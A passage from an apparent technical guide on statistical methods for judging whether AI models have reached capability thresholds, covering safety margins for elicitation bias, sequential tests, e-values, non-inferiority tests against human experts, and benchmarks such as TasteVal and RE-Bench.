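where $\Phi(x)$ is the share of a bell curve that lies below $x$ standard deviations above its mean. Suppose weak tools lower the score by about 10 points, with a standard deviation of 6, and tidy tasks raise it by about 4, with a standard deviation of 5. The average bias is 6 points and its standard deviation is $\sqrt{36+25}$, or 7.8. The probability of being above the line is then about 78%. The approximation fails for scores near 0% or 100%, where there may be no room for the full correction.

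The developer should use its best estimate of the bias here and leave any extra caution to the cut-off.

### How developers set margins

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) sets "alert thresholds" below its main capability levels to warn when a model might reach a level before the company's next full assessment. The gap, which the company calls a safety buffer, therefore has to cover future progress as well as errors in the test. Suppose the capability level is set at 60%, the test understates ability by 8 points, scores rise by 2 points a month and the next assessment is three months away. The alert should then come at 60 − 8 − 6, or 46%. The company says it may test more often or adjust the alerts if faster progress makes the buffer inadequate.

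An alert leads to closer examination before the company decides whether a model has reached a capability level. Gemini 3 Pro's score of 11 out of 12 put it above the alert threshold for hacking. Google DeepMind then looked at 13 harder challenges that simulated complete attacks, and the model solved none of them from start to finish. The company concluded that the model had not reached the capability level but kept its precautions in place. When the evidence is inconclusive, the company labels a model "cannot rule out being at the CCL" (critical capability level) and takes precautions as if it were. It initially gave an earlier model, Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, that label for weapons-related knowledge, but decided after further analysis that the model was below the level.

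Google DeepMind sees less need for a margin to cover what outsiders might achieve when it assesses research ability. A criminal group might work harder than the company's testers to get dangerous biological advice from a model, but the company doesn't expect anyone to put significantly more effort into AI research than it does. It can therefore also look at whether its own research is speeding up. The company's reasoning is a good argument for a smaller margin, but some margin is still needed because its researchers could find a better way to use the same model a few months after the assessment.

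Anthropic's 2025 policy allowed for such improvements more explicitly. The company would run a full assessment once a model's effective computing power had grown fourfold on relevant tests, or once six months of improvements in elicitation had accumulated. To pass, a model had to be unlikely to reach a threshold "absent surprising advances" in techniques available to a moderately well-resourced group. Testers also had to forecast informally how much scores would improve before the next round. If a model was just below a threshold, the company could allow less than the usual fourfold growth before the next step. It admitted that the effect of later improvements was very difficult to estimate.

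The EU's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), which covers general-purpose AI, also requires companies that sign it to include an "appropriate" safety margin when they judge whether a risk is acceptable, but it does not set a number. The margin must account for weak elicitation, improvements after the assessment and the past accuracy of similar assessments. Companies must describe their margins in a report to the EU's AI Office before they put a model on the market.

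### Whether margins are arbitrary

Because the code doesn't specify a number, a company could choose whatever margin gives the verdict it prefers, or change the margin later. If a model reaches an alert but still seems far from the capability level, Google DeepMind may update the alert as part of its response. That is sensible if the old alert was badly placed, but outsiders can't easily tell whether it was. The commentary *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* criticizes the framework for still relying on internal judgment with limited external accountability.

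Leaving out the margin is the same as setting it to zero, which assumes that the test has no bias or that its biases exactly cancel. The measured elicitation gaps make that hard to believe. A rough estimate of 8 points with a wide distribution around it is easier to defend than an unstated margin of zero.

A developer can also measure part of the bias by running all 20 tasks with its normal set-up, running them again with a much larger budget and better tools, and comparing the scores. It should not rerun only the failures, because that would raise the score even if the new set-up were no better. A model with a 50% chance of passing each task will pass about 10 of 20, and if the developer retries the other 10, it will pass about 5 of those, raising its score from 50% to 75%. If past models have repeatedly turned out to be more capable than their tests suggested, the developer can use the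 average shortfall as its starting estimate of the bias.

Reviewers who can't agree on a margin can instead calculate how large the bias would have to be to change the verdict. The results for 13 passes out of 20 are below.

| Cut-off | Verdict with no bias | What would reverse it |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | Declare | A score more than 16 points too high |
| 50% | Declare | A score more than 4 points too high |
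| 75% | Don't declare | A score more than 3 points too low |

With a 10% cut-off, the reviewers can probably declare that the system has reached the level without settling the argument, since few of them will think the score is 16 points too high. With a 75% cut-off, the verdict depends on whether better elicitation would add more than 3 points, and it has added several times that on some benchmarks. In that case, the developer should spend its remaining testing budget on a better set-up before paying for more tasks.

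## Deciding now or testing further

A developer with a close result can run more tasks before deciding yes or no. "Not yet decided" then becomes a third verdict, which needs rules for when testing stops and which precautions apply until then. Without them, a developer could put off an unwelcome answer indefinitely.

### Wald's sequential test

Wald's *Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses* (1945) describes a way to decide after every observation whether to stop testing. Manufacturers used the method to check the quality of wartime production.

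The developer begins by choosing two true scores that it wants to tell apart, here 50% (not reached) and 70% (reached). It then keeps a running total, which starts at zero. Each result changes the total by the logarithm of how much likelier that result is at 70% than at 50%:

$$\text{pass: } \ln\frac{0.70}{0.50}=+0.336 \qquad \text{failure: } \ln\frac{0.30}{0.50}=-0.511$$

After each task, the developer compares the total, called the log-likelihood ratio, with two boundaries. If $\alpha$ is the acceptable rate of false alarms and $\beta$ the acceptable rate of misses, the boundaries are approximately

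$$\text{declare at } \ln\frac{1-\beta}{\alpha}, \qquad \text{rule out at } \ln\frac{\beta}{1-\alpha}.$$

With both rates at 5%, these are +2.94 and −2.94. In between, the developer runs another task.

Thirteen passes and 7 failures give a total of 13 × 0.336 − 7 × 0.511, or about +0.80, so testing continues. After 20 tasks, the developer would need at least 16 passes to declare that the model has the capability, or 8 or fewer to rule it out. Testing would have ended sooner for a very strong or very weak model, since nine straight passes or six straight failures at the start are enough to decide.

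TU Berlin's *Wald's Sequential Probability Ratio Test (SPRT)* estimates the test's average length by dividing the average final total by the average change per task. For a model with a true score of 70%, the total ends at 2.65 on average and rises by an average of 0.082 per task, which gives about 32 tasks. The actual average is two or three tasks higher because the total usually overshoots the boundary slightly. A fixed-size test with the same error rates needs about 62 tasks.

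Wald and Wolfowitz proved that no other test with error rates this low needs fewer observations on average when one of the two hypotheses is true. Doerks, Ekström and Wang (2026), in *The relative efficiency of sequential tests*, calculated the saving for an idealised continuous version of the test. It is 51% when both error rates are 5%, and between 36% and 75% whenever the two rates are equal.

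These are averages, and models near the line take longer. A model with a true score of 60% would need between 50 and 60 tasks on average, and more than 100 at least one time in ten. If the tasks are independent, the total eventually crosses a boundary even for such a model. *Trial Sequential Analysis in systematic reviews with meta-analysis* (Wetterslev, Jakobsen and Gluud, 2017) therefore overstates the problem when it suggests that doctors rarely adopted Wald's test because it never ends if the truth lies between the two hypotheses. But the test has no maximum length, so a developer could run out of tasks before it ends. With only 20 tasks, a model with a true score of either 50% or 70% would reach a boundary about a third of the time.

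The order of the tasks also matters, because if the easy ones come first, a mediocre model can cross the upper boundary before it attempts a hard one. In *Knowing When to Stop*, a paper from the UK's AI Security Institute, Pilditch (2026) therefore requires a random order and notes that the institute's own testing software doesn't shuffle tasks by default.

A developer that considers misses worse than false alarms can set unequal error rates, which shifts both boundaries.

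| False alarms allowed | Misses allowed | Rule out at | Declare at | Average tasks, true score 50% | Average tasks, true score 70% | Fixed-size test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | −2.94 | +2.94 | 30 | 32 | 62 |
| 10% | 1% | −4.50 | +2.29 | 44 | 27 | 73 |
| 1% | 10% | −2.29 | +4.50 | 26 | 46 | 77 |

In the second row, the developer declares the capability reached on weaker evidence but needs much stronger evidence to rule it out. The verdict with the stricter requirement takes longer to reach, so the worst-case saving shrinks. Doerks and colleagues show that this saving can almost vanish when both error rates are tiny and very unequal. A total of +0.80 is inconclusive in all three rows.

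### Why stopping at a good moment misleads

A developer can check the results repeatedly with Wald's boundaries but not with the fixed-sample rules, whose error rates hold only if the developer chose the number of tasks in advance.

Suppose a developer would prefer not to declare that its model has reached the capability level. It runs 20 tasks and stops if the score is below the 60% line. Otherwise, it runs 20 more and uses the combined score. If the model's true score is 70%, the developer fails to declare 14% of the time, compared with 11% if it always stops at 20 tasks and 6% if it always runs 40. The developer makes more mistakes than if it always stopped at 20, despite collecting more evidence on average, because the score has two chances to fall below the line.

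When researchers apply a 5% test repeatedly to accumulating data and stop at the first significant result, the chance of a false positive rises with the number of looks. Wetterslev and colleagues put it at 8% with two looks, 14% with five, 25% with 20 and 37% with 100. The practice is common. *Game-Theoretic Statistics and Safe Anytime-Valid Inference* (Ramdas, Grünwald and colleagues, 2022) cites an anonymous survey of over 2,000 psychologists in which 56% admitted checking for significance before deciding whether to collect more data.

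Stopping too soon can have lasting effects. Four trials of cooling patients after cardiac arrest gave a combined 95% interval for the relative risk of death of 0.70 to 1.00, which seemed to show a benefit. For ten years, guidelines recommended cooling, and nobody ran another trial comparing it with no temperature control. Wetterslev and colleagues calculate that an interval adjusted for repeated analysis would have run from 0.63 to 1.12, which is inconclusive. After a larger trial, the apparent benefit was no longer significant.

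One remedy is to plan in advance when to check the results and use a stricter test at each check. James Lind Library's *Long overdue recognition of Klim McPherson's 1974 article on sequential analysis* describes a case in which ten checks raised a 5% error rate to nearly 20%, and a cut-off of 1.07% at every check brought it back to 5%. *Stop Guessing When to Stop Testing* (Arviv, Greenewald and colleagues, 2026) applies this approach to AI benchmarks, with a check after each batch of questions. The method cut costs by 80% with an accepted margin of 2.5 points either way.

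That saving came from stopping once the score was precise enough, which is the wrong goal when deciding whether a model has reached a capability level. A model that passes nearly everything is clearly above a 60% threshold long before anyone knows whether its true score is 90% or 95%, while a model at 61% may need a far more precise estimate. Arviv and colleagues also offer a rule that stops testing once the score is confidently above or below a set threshold, which suits this decision better.

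### Evidence that allows continuous looking

A developer can't always plan when it will look at the results, because a grader may fall ill or the company may move the release date. An *e-value* measures evidence in a way that remains valid under such changes. It is defined by having an average of at most 1 if the hypothesis under test is true. *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (2026) explains it as a gambler's winnings from betting against the hypothesis at fair odds.

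To test the hypothesis that the true score is 50%, the gambler starts with $1 and bets everything on each task. A pass multiplies the money by 0.70/0.50, or 1.4, and a failure by 0.30/0.50, or 0.6. If the hypothesis is true, the average multiplier is 1, so the gambler makes no profit on average, and the chance of ever reaching $20 is at most 1 in 20, however long the betting goes on. The developer can therefore check after every task, declare that the system has reached the capability level when the money reaches $20, and keep the chance of a false alarm to at most 5%. The same limit holds for true scores below 50%, where the bets lose money on average.

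After 13 passes and 7 failures, the gambler has $2.22, which is Wald's running total without the logarithm. Wald's error rates assume that the developer keeps testing until the total crosses a boundary, but the e-value's guarantee still holds if the developer stops early or adds a new batch of tasks later. To rule the capability out, a second gambler can bet in the same way against a true score of 70%.

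The gambler must still place each bet before seeing the result, and *E-values as statistical evidence* (2026) adds that the decision to stop can depend only on results already observed. Ramdas and colleagues warn that the method may have less power to detect a real effect than a test designed for one fixed sample.

A *confidence sequence* does the same for intervals. Howard, Ramdas and colleagues (2018) define it in *Time-uniform, nonparametric, nonasymptotic confidence sequences* as a series of intervals, one after each observation, with at least a 95% chance that *all* of them contain the true score. An ordinary 95% interval has that chance of containing the true score only at a single sample size chosen in advance.

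A developer can build a confidence sequence from bets. If the gambler spreads the dollar evenly over all possible true scores $q$, the winnings against a particular true score $p$ after 13 passes and 7 failures are

$$\frac{\int_0^1 q^{13}(1-q)^{7}\,dq}{p^{13}(1-p)^{7}}.$$

The interval contains every $p$ for which this is below 20. Here it runs from 33% to 90%, about one and a half times as wide as the Wilson interval of 43% to 82%, because it allows looking at the results at any time. Howard and colleagues found that this generally widened their own intervals by less than a factor of two.

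Bayesian probabilities need less adjustment. If the developer chose its prior before seeing any data, 13 passes out of 20 give the same posterior however it decided when to stop. But a decision rule based on the posterior can still produce more false alarms with more looks. *Do we need to adjust for interim analyses* found that the false-positive rate in simulated medical trials rose as researchers added chances to stop early for success. A posterior of 95% is still the right degree of belief if the prior was sound, but among models with a true score of exactly 50%, more will reach 95% at some point if the developer keeps checking. A developer that is minimising its own expected losses can use the posterior. If it has promised regulators a maximum rate of false alarms, it needs stricter cut-offs or an e-value.

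### What another batch of tasks is worth

None of these methods takes account of what testing costs. Jackson, Johnson and colleagues (2021), in *A guide to value of information methods for prioritising research*, define the *expected value of sample information* as the expected benefit of collecting a particular set of data before deciding. A developer should keep testing only while

$$\text{expected loss now} - \text{expected loss after testing} > \text{cost of testing and delay}.$$

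If a false alarm means a loss of 30 units and a miss means a loss of 10, the cut-off for declaring is 75%. The reviewer who is 69% sure that the true score is 70% and not 50% is below that cut-off, so the best decision now is not to declare, with an expected loss of 0.69 × 10, or 6.9 units.

If the developer ran 20 new tasks, it would declare if the model passed 13 or more of them. A model with a true score of 50% does that 13% of the time, and one with a true score of 70% falls short 23% of the time. The expected loss after testing is therefore

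$$0.31\times0.13\times30+0.69\times0.23\times10\approx2.8,$$

and the new tasks are worth 6.9 − 2.8, or 4.1 units, before costs.

Delay reduces the value of further testing. Suppose the losses build up evenly over the ten weeks until the next assessment, and the new tasks take two weeks. The results can then improve the decision for only the last eight weeks, so they are worth 3.3 units. The developer should run the tasks if they cost less than that.

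If a false alarm instead carries a loss of 10 units and a miss a loss of 90, the reviewer should already declare that the system has reached the level, with an expected loss of 3.1 units. Only 8 or fewer passes on the 20 new tasks would reverse that decision, and running them would reduce the expected loss by less than 0.5 units. Even a perfect test could reduce it by no more than 3.1 units, so the developer can stop without further calculation if testing itself would add a larger loss than that.

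A developer that considers only the next few tasks may stop too early. In this second case, a batch of five tasks has no value by itself, because even five failures would leave the probability above the 10% cut-off. But the batch could be the start of a longer test that changes the verdict. In *A Pragmatic Bayesian Adaptive Trial Design Based on the Value of Information*, Dymock, Marsh and colleagues (2026) show how to account for the option of continuing, although the calculation quickly becomes impractical as the number of future points at which the developer could stop grows.

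### What should hold in the meantime

Dymock and colleagues also count the gains and losses during a trial, which depend on the treatment patients receive in it. For an AI developer, the equivalent of that treatment is the interim default, the precautions that apply until the developer reaches a verdict.

If a false alarm is a loss of 10 units and a miss is a loss of 90, the expected loss from two weeks without safeguards is 0.69 × 18, or about 12 units, compared with about 0.6 for two weeks with them. Going without safeguards during testing would therefore lose far more than the new tasks could gain, so a developer facing these losses should put the safeguards in place before it tests further. Anthropic did something similar when it released Claude Opus 4 under provisional protections. The case for interim precautions is strongest when the company can easily reverse them, as it can with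 extra monitoring.

Developers often have to stop testing because of a release date, before the evidence is conclusive. If the developer in the example has to stop Wald's test after 20 tasks, it will have to fall back on the default decision in about two thirds of cases.

| Default if still undecided after 20 tasks | False alarms, true score 50% | Misses, true score 70% |
|---|---|---|
| Declare | 68% | 1% |
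| Don't declare | 1% | 69% |

The developer aimed to keep both error rates at 5%, but the deadline has made one of the errors more than ten times as common. The developer also controls the deadline, so if the default is not to declare, it can avoid a declaration by releasing early. It should therefore publish the default and the maximum length of the test in advance, and delay the release if it isn't willing to apply the default. If the result is still undecided at release, the developer could apply the precautions of an early warning to the model until it finishes testing.

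A developer who reruns the same 20 tasks to save time learns nothing about how the model does on other tasks. Yet if the model passed the same 13 each time, every run would add another 0.80 to Wald's total, and the fourth would take it past +2.94, at which point the developer would declare that the model had reached the capability level. Pilditch's software avoids this by using separate stopping rules for repeats of a task and for the number of tasks.

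Starting from +0.80, the developer would need about 25 more tasks on average if the true score is 70%, and about 35 if it is 50%. One expert attempt at each task takes two eight-hour days, so the attempts would take 400 to 560 hours of expert time, on top of the work of writing the tasks. Unless the developer has spare tasks ready before it starts, it probably won't finish by the release date.

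## Testing the claim that AI matches expert researchers

In the 20-task example, the developer set the threshold at 60%. Many thresholds instead describe an AI system that can do what experts do, so the developer has to measure the experts too, and their score is as uncertain as the model's. Suppose an expert attempts each of the 20 tasks once and passes 14, while the model passes 13. If the two sets of results are independent, the standard error of the difference is about 15 percentage points. The 90% confidence interval for the difference runs from the model being 29 points worse than the expert to 19 points better.

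### Why "no significant difference" is not a match

In an ordinary significance test, researchers check whether their results would be surprising if the two true scores were equal. A gap of one task in 20 would not be surprising, so the developer could truthfully report that the model did not differ significantly from the expert. But the developer could say the same of a much weaker model if there were few enough tasks. With only five tasks, a model that passed one would not differ significantly from an expert who passed four.

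Researchers often mistake a non-significant result for evidence of no effect. *Equivalence Tests* (Lakens, 2017) found 108 articles in one psychology journal that used the words "no effect". In almost all of them, the researchers had only failed to find a significant effect, which can happen even when the effect is real if the study is too small.

Researchers comparing drugs once declared two versions equivalent if a study found no significant difference and had an estimated 80% chance of detecting an important one. In *A Comparison of the Two One-Sided Tests Procedure and the Power Approach* (1987), Schuirmann, a statistician at the US Food and Drug Administration, showed that this doesn't work. He considered two versions of a drug that count as equivalent if their average absorption differs by less than 20 units. Suppose a small study finds a difference of 10. If the standard error is 6,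 the difference is not significant and the researchers declare the versions equivalent. If the standard error is 2, the same difference is significant and they don't, although the evidence that the true difference is below 20 is much stronger.

### Non-inferiority and equivalence

A better test starts from the *non-inferiority margin*, the largest shortfall against human experts that still counts as matching them. Let $\delta$ be the AI's true average minus the experts' true average, and let $M$ be the margin. In a *non-inferiority test*, the developer tries to reject the hypothesis that the AI is worse by the margin or more:

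$$H_0:\ \delta\le -M \qquad\text{against}\qquad H_1:\ \delta>-M.$$

In an *equivalence test*, it also tries to reject the hypothesis that the AI is better by the margin or more:

$$H_0:\ \delta\le -M\ \text{ or }\ \delta\ge M \qquad\text{against}\qquad H_1:\ -M<\delta<M.$$

The *two one-sided tests* procedure, or TOST, deals with each end separately. From the measured difference $d$ and its standard error $SE$, the developer calculates

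$$t_L=\frac{d+M}{SE} \qquad\text{and}\qquad t_U=\frac{M-d}{SE}.$$

Under TOST, the AI and the experts count as equivalent only if both test statistics reach a critical value, which is 1.645 in a large sample if each test has a 5% error rate. Non-inferiority requires only $t_L$ to reach that value. Schuirmann notes that TOST gives the same result as checking whether the whole 90% confidence interval lies between $-M$ and $+M$. A capability threshold usually calls for non-inferiority, since a model far better than the experts also meets the threshold.

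Now suppose graders award partial credit, on a scale where experts average 1.00. The AI averages 0.95, the standard error of the difference is 0.08 and the margin is 0.15. Then $t_L = 0.10/0.08 = 1.25$, which is too low, and $t_U = 0.20/0.08 = 2.5$, which is high enough. The 90% interval for the difference runs from about −0.18 to +0.08.

The interval includes zero, so the AI is not significantly worse than the experts. It also includes the margin of −0.15, so the developer has not shown non-inferiority, and nobody has shown that the AI falls short by more than the margin. Lakens calls a result "undetermined" when it shows neither a difference nor equivalence.

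In a Bayesian analysis with a flat prior, the probability that the shortfall is smaller than the margin is about 89%. The non-inferiority test in effect requires 95%, which makes sense only if wrongly declaring a match is about 19 times as bad as wrongly failing to declare one.

If the AI's true shortfall is 0.05, a study of this size has only a 35% chance of showing non-inferiority. To have an 80% chance, the developer needs

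$$(1.645+0.842)\times SE = 0.15-0.05,$$

which gives a standard error of 0.040. That is half the present one, so the developer needs about four times as much data. If the AI were truly as good as the experts, less than twice the data would do.

AI researchers have begun to use equivalence tests, mostly with far more questions than a research suite contains. *Generating Workflow DAGs from Natural Language with Non-Reasoning LLMs* (2026) applies a margin of 5 points to 635 test items. It found one system equivalent to GPT-5.2, but needed a margin of 7 points to establish equivalence to Claude Opus 4.6, a result it reports as "near-parity". *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026) uses a margin of 2 points on 1,037 questions from a law school admission test. It reports no equivalence test for a separate official exam because that exam's 77 questions were too few for that margin.

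### Who has to show what

A developer has to rule out a large shortfall to claim that its AI matches experts, but has to demonstrate one to deny that the AI has a dangerous capability. The table gives the AI averages that would support each claim when experts average 1.00 and the margin is 0.15.

| Claim | Where the 90% interval must lie | AI average needed now | With four times the data |
|---|---|---|---|
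| The AI matches or beats experts | Entirely above −0.15 | About 0.98 or more | About 0.92 or more |
| The AI and experts are equivalent | Entirely between −0.15 and +0.15 | About 0.98 to 1.02 | About 0.92 to 1.08 |
| The AI falls short by more than the margin | Entirely below −0.15 | About 0.72 or less | About 0.78 or less |

If an AI averages anywhere from 0.72 to 0.98, the present data don't establish whether it matches experts. A developer's statement that "we have not shown that the model matches experts" is therefore almost no evidence about whether the model is safe.

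A developer also cannot deny a capability by showing that the model is significantly worse than experts. If the standard error were 0.02, a shortfall of 0.05 would be statistically significant, but the model would still match the experts to within the margin.

### Choosing the margin

Drug companies often test a new drug against an established one because giving patients a placebo would be unethical. The FDA's *Non-Inferiority Clinical Trials to Establish Effectiveness* (2016) describes how to set the margin in two steps. The company first uses past trials to estimate how much the established drug improves on a placebo, usually taking the cautious end of a 95% interval. It then decides how much of that benefit patients could acceptably lose, and that amount is the margin. In past trials, the heart-attack drug streptokinase reduced the death rate by 2.6 percentage points, with a cautious estimate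 of 2.1. A rival drug, reteplase, could lose at most half of the 2.1 points, so its margin was 1.05 points.

A trial comparing the anticoagulant ximelagatran with warfarin, which prevents strokes in people with an irregular heartbeat, ended much like the worked example. To show that ximelagatran was non-inferior, the trial had to rule out a relative risk of 1.378 or more. The measured relative risk was 1.39, with a 95% interval from 0.91 to 2.12. The two drugs did not differ significantly, but patients on ximelagatran might have had twice as many strokes. The FDA cites the trial as an example of failing to show non-inferiority.

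For research tasks, the counterpart of the placebo is a worker whom the threshold does not describe. Suppose the threshold describes senior researchers, and junior engineers average 0.80 on the same suite, 0.20 below the seniors. A margin of 0.15 would let a model lose three quarters of the seniors' advantage and still count as matching them. A margin of 0.10, half the advantage, is easier to defend. But if the model's true shortfall is 0.05, the developer would need about 16 times the original data for an 80% chance of success with that margin. Similarly, the FDA acknowledges that margins stricter than half the benefit are unusual in large heart-disease trials because the trials would become too large to run.

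Lakens suggests that psychologists who have no better way to choose a margin should set it at the smallest effect they have the resources to detect. That would be a bad rule for capability claims, because a developer with a smaller suite could claim a wider margin. In the worked example, the rule gives a margin of about 0.23, and the AI would pass.

A wider margin can be reasonable. The FDA allows one when a new drug has some other advantage, such as fewer side effects. *A General Framework for Designing and Evaluating Active-Controlled Trials with Non-Inferiority Objectives* (2025) notes that if the established treatment is highly effective, a new one may be valuable even though it fails the traditional criterion. Similarly, an AI that averages 0.80 may be a poor substitute for any one expert, but a company that can cheaply run a thousand copies might still greatly speed up its research.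 Parity with an individual expert may therefore be too strict a requirement for a threshold about the pace of progress.

Drug margins are also a poor model because companies run these trials mainly to show that a drug works. FDA warns that a successful trial will rarely justify calling two drugs equivalent or similar, and it expects a smaller margin for a claim of equivalence. It normally uses a 95% interval, which would raise the data needed in the worked example from four times the original amount to five. A developer should commit to both the margin and the interval before testing, because FDA does not accept a margin chosen to fit the results after a drug fails to show superiority.

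### Whether the test could have revealed a gap

Two drugs can look equally effective in a trial because both worked or because neither did. *Assay sensitivity* is a trial's ability to detect a difference of a given size if one exists. *Through the looking glass* points out that a trial without it can still produce a finding of non-inferiority, whereas a trial designed to show superiority would probably fail. The European regulator therefore suggests adding a placebo group where that is ethical.

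A model can match experts on research tasks without having their ability if the tasks are so easy that everyone does well, so hard that everyone fails, or so loosely graded that good and bad work get similar marks. A developer can check for this by testing a clearly weaker system on the same tasks. This is easier than the equivalent check in medicine, because nobody is harmed if an old model does badly. If the weaker system also matches the experts, the tasks cannot support a claim of parity.

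Careless testing usually makes two drugs look more alike, which favours a finding of non-inferiority. When an AI is compared with experts on research tasks, the direction of the bias depends on the mistake. Experts who are tired, underpaid or unfamiliar with the software will make the AI look better, which helps a developer that wants to advertise parity. A developer that wants to deny a capability benefits if the AI is given poor tools, because it will then look worse. A reviewer should look hardest for errors that favour the developer's claim.

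Standards can also drift if each new drug has to match only the last one approved. Suppose the margin is 0.15 and each of three successive drugs is truly 0.10 worse than the one before. All three could pass, and the third would be 0.30 worse than the original. *Bio-Creep in Non-Inferiority Clinical Trials* (Everson-Stewart and Emerson, 2010) simulated this drift and found that it was rare, except when the established drug's effect changed from one trial to the next. *A victim of its own progress*, a review of migraine trials, recommends basing margins partly on the original comparisons with a placebo.

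An AI developer could make this mistake by showing that a cheaper model matches an older one that once matched experts. A developer denying a capability could make the opposite mistake if each model is only slightly better than the last one the developer cleared, but the series as a whole reaches expert level. Comparing every model with the original expert attempts avoids both problems, provided the tasks stay secret and the conditions stay the same.

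### RE-Bench and TasteVal

METR's RE-Bench, from 2024, was an early attempt to compare AI systems with experts on research engineering. METR collected 71 eight-hour expert attempts across the benchmark's seven tasks, or about ten per task, for a total of 568 hours.

Ten attempts give a fair idea of how experts do in one environment, but seven environments are a small sample of research problems. If the gap between a model and the experts varied across environments with a standard deviation of 0.21, the standard error of the average gap would be 0.21/√7, or 0.08, even with unlimited attempts in each. METR would have needed 28 environments to halve that error. Having only seven also raises the critical value from 1.645 to 1.94.

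Later models have nearly saturated RE-Bench, so current evidence has to come from harder tasks. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) compared models with 24 experts from organisations including OpenAI and Google DeepMind. It tested experimental taste, the ability to choose good experiments and draw the right conclusions from them. On each of eight tasks, the expert or model designed the experiments, and the same separate AI agent wrote and ran the code for everyone. The main measure is the *compute multiplier*, which is the compute the expert baseline needs to reach a given score divided by the compute the model needs. A multiplier of 2 means the model reaches that score with half the compute.

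| Model | Compute multiplier | 95% interval | Verdict if 0.8 or more counts as matching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 2.30 | 1.15 to 4.37 | Matches, and beats the baseline |
| Claude Fable 5.1 (seven tasks) | 1.68 | 0.76 to 3.81 | Undetermined |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.84 | 0.45 to 1.78 | Undetermined |

The cut-off of 0.8, which would let a model use up to 25% more computing than the experts, is only an illustration. Fable 5.1 would pass with a cut-off of 0.75, but Opus 4.8 would fail even at 0.5. The difference between Opus 4.8 and the experts isn't statistically significant, but the model may need anywhere from just over half to more than twice as much computing as they do.

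The tasks separate strong researchers from weak ones. OpenAI's older model o1 had a multiplier of only 0.07, so the result for Opus 5.5 doesn't just reflect a test that any model would pass. The intervals are wide mainly because the multipliers often differ by orders of magnitude between tasks.

Even a clear result applies only to the kind of work tested. TasteVal's tasks come with a fast and reliable score, which real research often lacks. When Jaffe and Sherburn withheld the scoring function on four tasks, the multiplier for Claude Opus 5.0 fell from 1.12 to 0.54. The drop was not statistically significant, but a test on four tasks could easily miss a real drop. The experts never attempted the tasks without the scoring function, so their scores might have fallen too. The study also doesn't test whether a model can choose a problem worth solving.

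### How much time and money

Whether an AI matches experts can depend on how much time each is given. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (Gusev and Bernal Neira, 2026) reports that AI agents from 2024 and 2025 did better than experts on AI research tasks when time was short and worse when it was long. A developer could therefore have claimed or denied parity with experts by choosing the time limit.

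One possible explanation, from Cunningham's *Expenditure on Agents* (2026), is that agents tend either to do a task more cheaply than people or to be unable to do it at all, so extra spending on them soon stops helping. METR tested this on a public contest to speed up the training of a small language model. Each 1% improvement had taken people roughly 16 hours, worth about $2,500, according to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric to calculate exactly when AI agents become more expensive than humans*. METR then gave six models a budget of up to $10,000 each to improve an already highly optimised version, and they made only small contributions. At the human rate, $10,000 would have paid for about four 1% improvements, although METR considers its estimate of the human cost very uncertain.

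But a short time limit can also understate what an AI can do. In *AutoDataBench* (2026), which tests whether agents can write training tasks for other models, the model Kimi K3 scored 0.184 when given 45 minutes and 0.541 when given 180. If experts had scored 0.40, Kimi K3 would have trailed them by a wide margin at 45 minutes but clearly beaten them at 180.

The test budget should be based on the threshold. Anthropic's threshold allows a model to cost up to five times as much as the staff. An expert's run in TasteVal cost $9,123 on average, including salary, so the model's budget would be about $45,000 per run. Opus 5.5 cost $282 per run, so TasteVal may understate what the model could do with the budget that threshold allows. A developer that can't afford such runs should at least test several budgets and report whether the score is still rising at the largest.

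### Which attempts and which experts

TasteVal sets a demanding standard by comparing each model's average over six runs with the best expert attempt at each task. If individual attempts by equally able experts average 1.00 with a standard deviation of 0.20, the best of three will average about 1.17 through luck alone. An AI that scores 0.95 would then be 0.05 behind the typical attempt but 0.22 behind the baseline. Opus 4.8 may therefore have come closer to a typical expert than its multiplier suggests.

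The fair comparison depends on how the company would use the model. If it can run the model ten times and identify the best result automatically, it gets the best of the ten. If an expert has to read all ten to find the best, the average is a better guide, and the comparison should also count the expert's time. Either way, the company should not compare the AI's best attempt with the experts' average.

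*AppSci-Bench* (2026), which tests whether AI can build useful agents for businesses, uses a comparison that instead favors the AI. Two people attempted each task, and the study compares their results with the average of three successful builds by Claude Opus 4.8, leaving out failed builds. It reports that neither side was consistently ahead and that human and AI scores were strongly correlated. Neither finding establishes parity. AI scores would correlate perfectly with human scores even if they were exactly 0.20 lower on every task.

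The people in that study could also use Opus 4.8, which narrows the difference between their results and the AI's. Drug trials have a similar problem when patients switch treatments. *Non-adherence in non-inferiority trials* reports that if 10% of participants switch, the chance of wrongly finding non-inferiority can rise from 2.5% to between 8% and 10%. Experts with AI assistants are the right comparison for judging whether a company could now do without its staff, but not for OpenAI's High threshold, which uses 2024 as its reference point. TasteVal's experts had no AI help with designing experiments or interpreting results.

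When an AI is compared with expert researchers, which of their decisions are sampled matters as much as which researchers are chosen. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes 129 moments in real research sessions at which a model proposed the next step. In 64% of cases, another model that could see how the session turned out rated Claude Mythos Preview's proposal above the researcher's. But Anthropic had picked moments when the researcher was about to take a detour, and says that the comparison is not like for like. A model could beat researchers at those moments and still make worse decisions than they do over a whole project. To test for parity, Anthropic would have to sample moments at random, including ones when the researcher was right.

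## Using trend forecasts as prior evidence

Expert attempts cost so much that a developer will rarely have enough of them to settle a close case. But the developer usually has scores from many earlier models, and a forecast made from those scores can serve as the prior. A reviewer who starts with a uniform prior instead ignores those scores.

### From a trend to a prior

The developer plots the abilities of earlier models against their release dates, fits a line, and extends it to the new model's date to forecast the model's score. The developer then works out how wrong the forecast could be, runs the test, and combines the forecast with the test result.

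It is easy to make the forecast look more precise than it is. Suppose the $n$ earlier models typically lie a distance $\sigma$ from the line. If $t_i$ are their release dates, $\bar t$ is the average date and $t$ is the new model's date, the standard deviation of the forecast is

$$s_f=\sigma\sqrt{1+\frac1n+\frac{(t-\bar t)^2}{\sum_i(t_i-\bar t)^2}}.$$

The 1 under the square root accounts for the new model's own distance from the trend, and the other terms account for uncertainty about where the line is. If six earlier models came out at equal intervals and $\sigma$ is 6 points, the forecast for the seventh model has a standard deviation of about 8 points, and the forecast for the tenth about 11. Both figures assume that the trend stays straight.

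A percentage score can't follow a straight line for long, because it has to stop at 100%. Forecasters therefore usually fit the line to a scale with no ceiling and convert the result to a percentage.

### How a capability index is made

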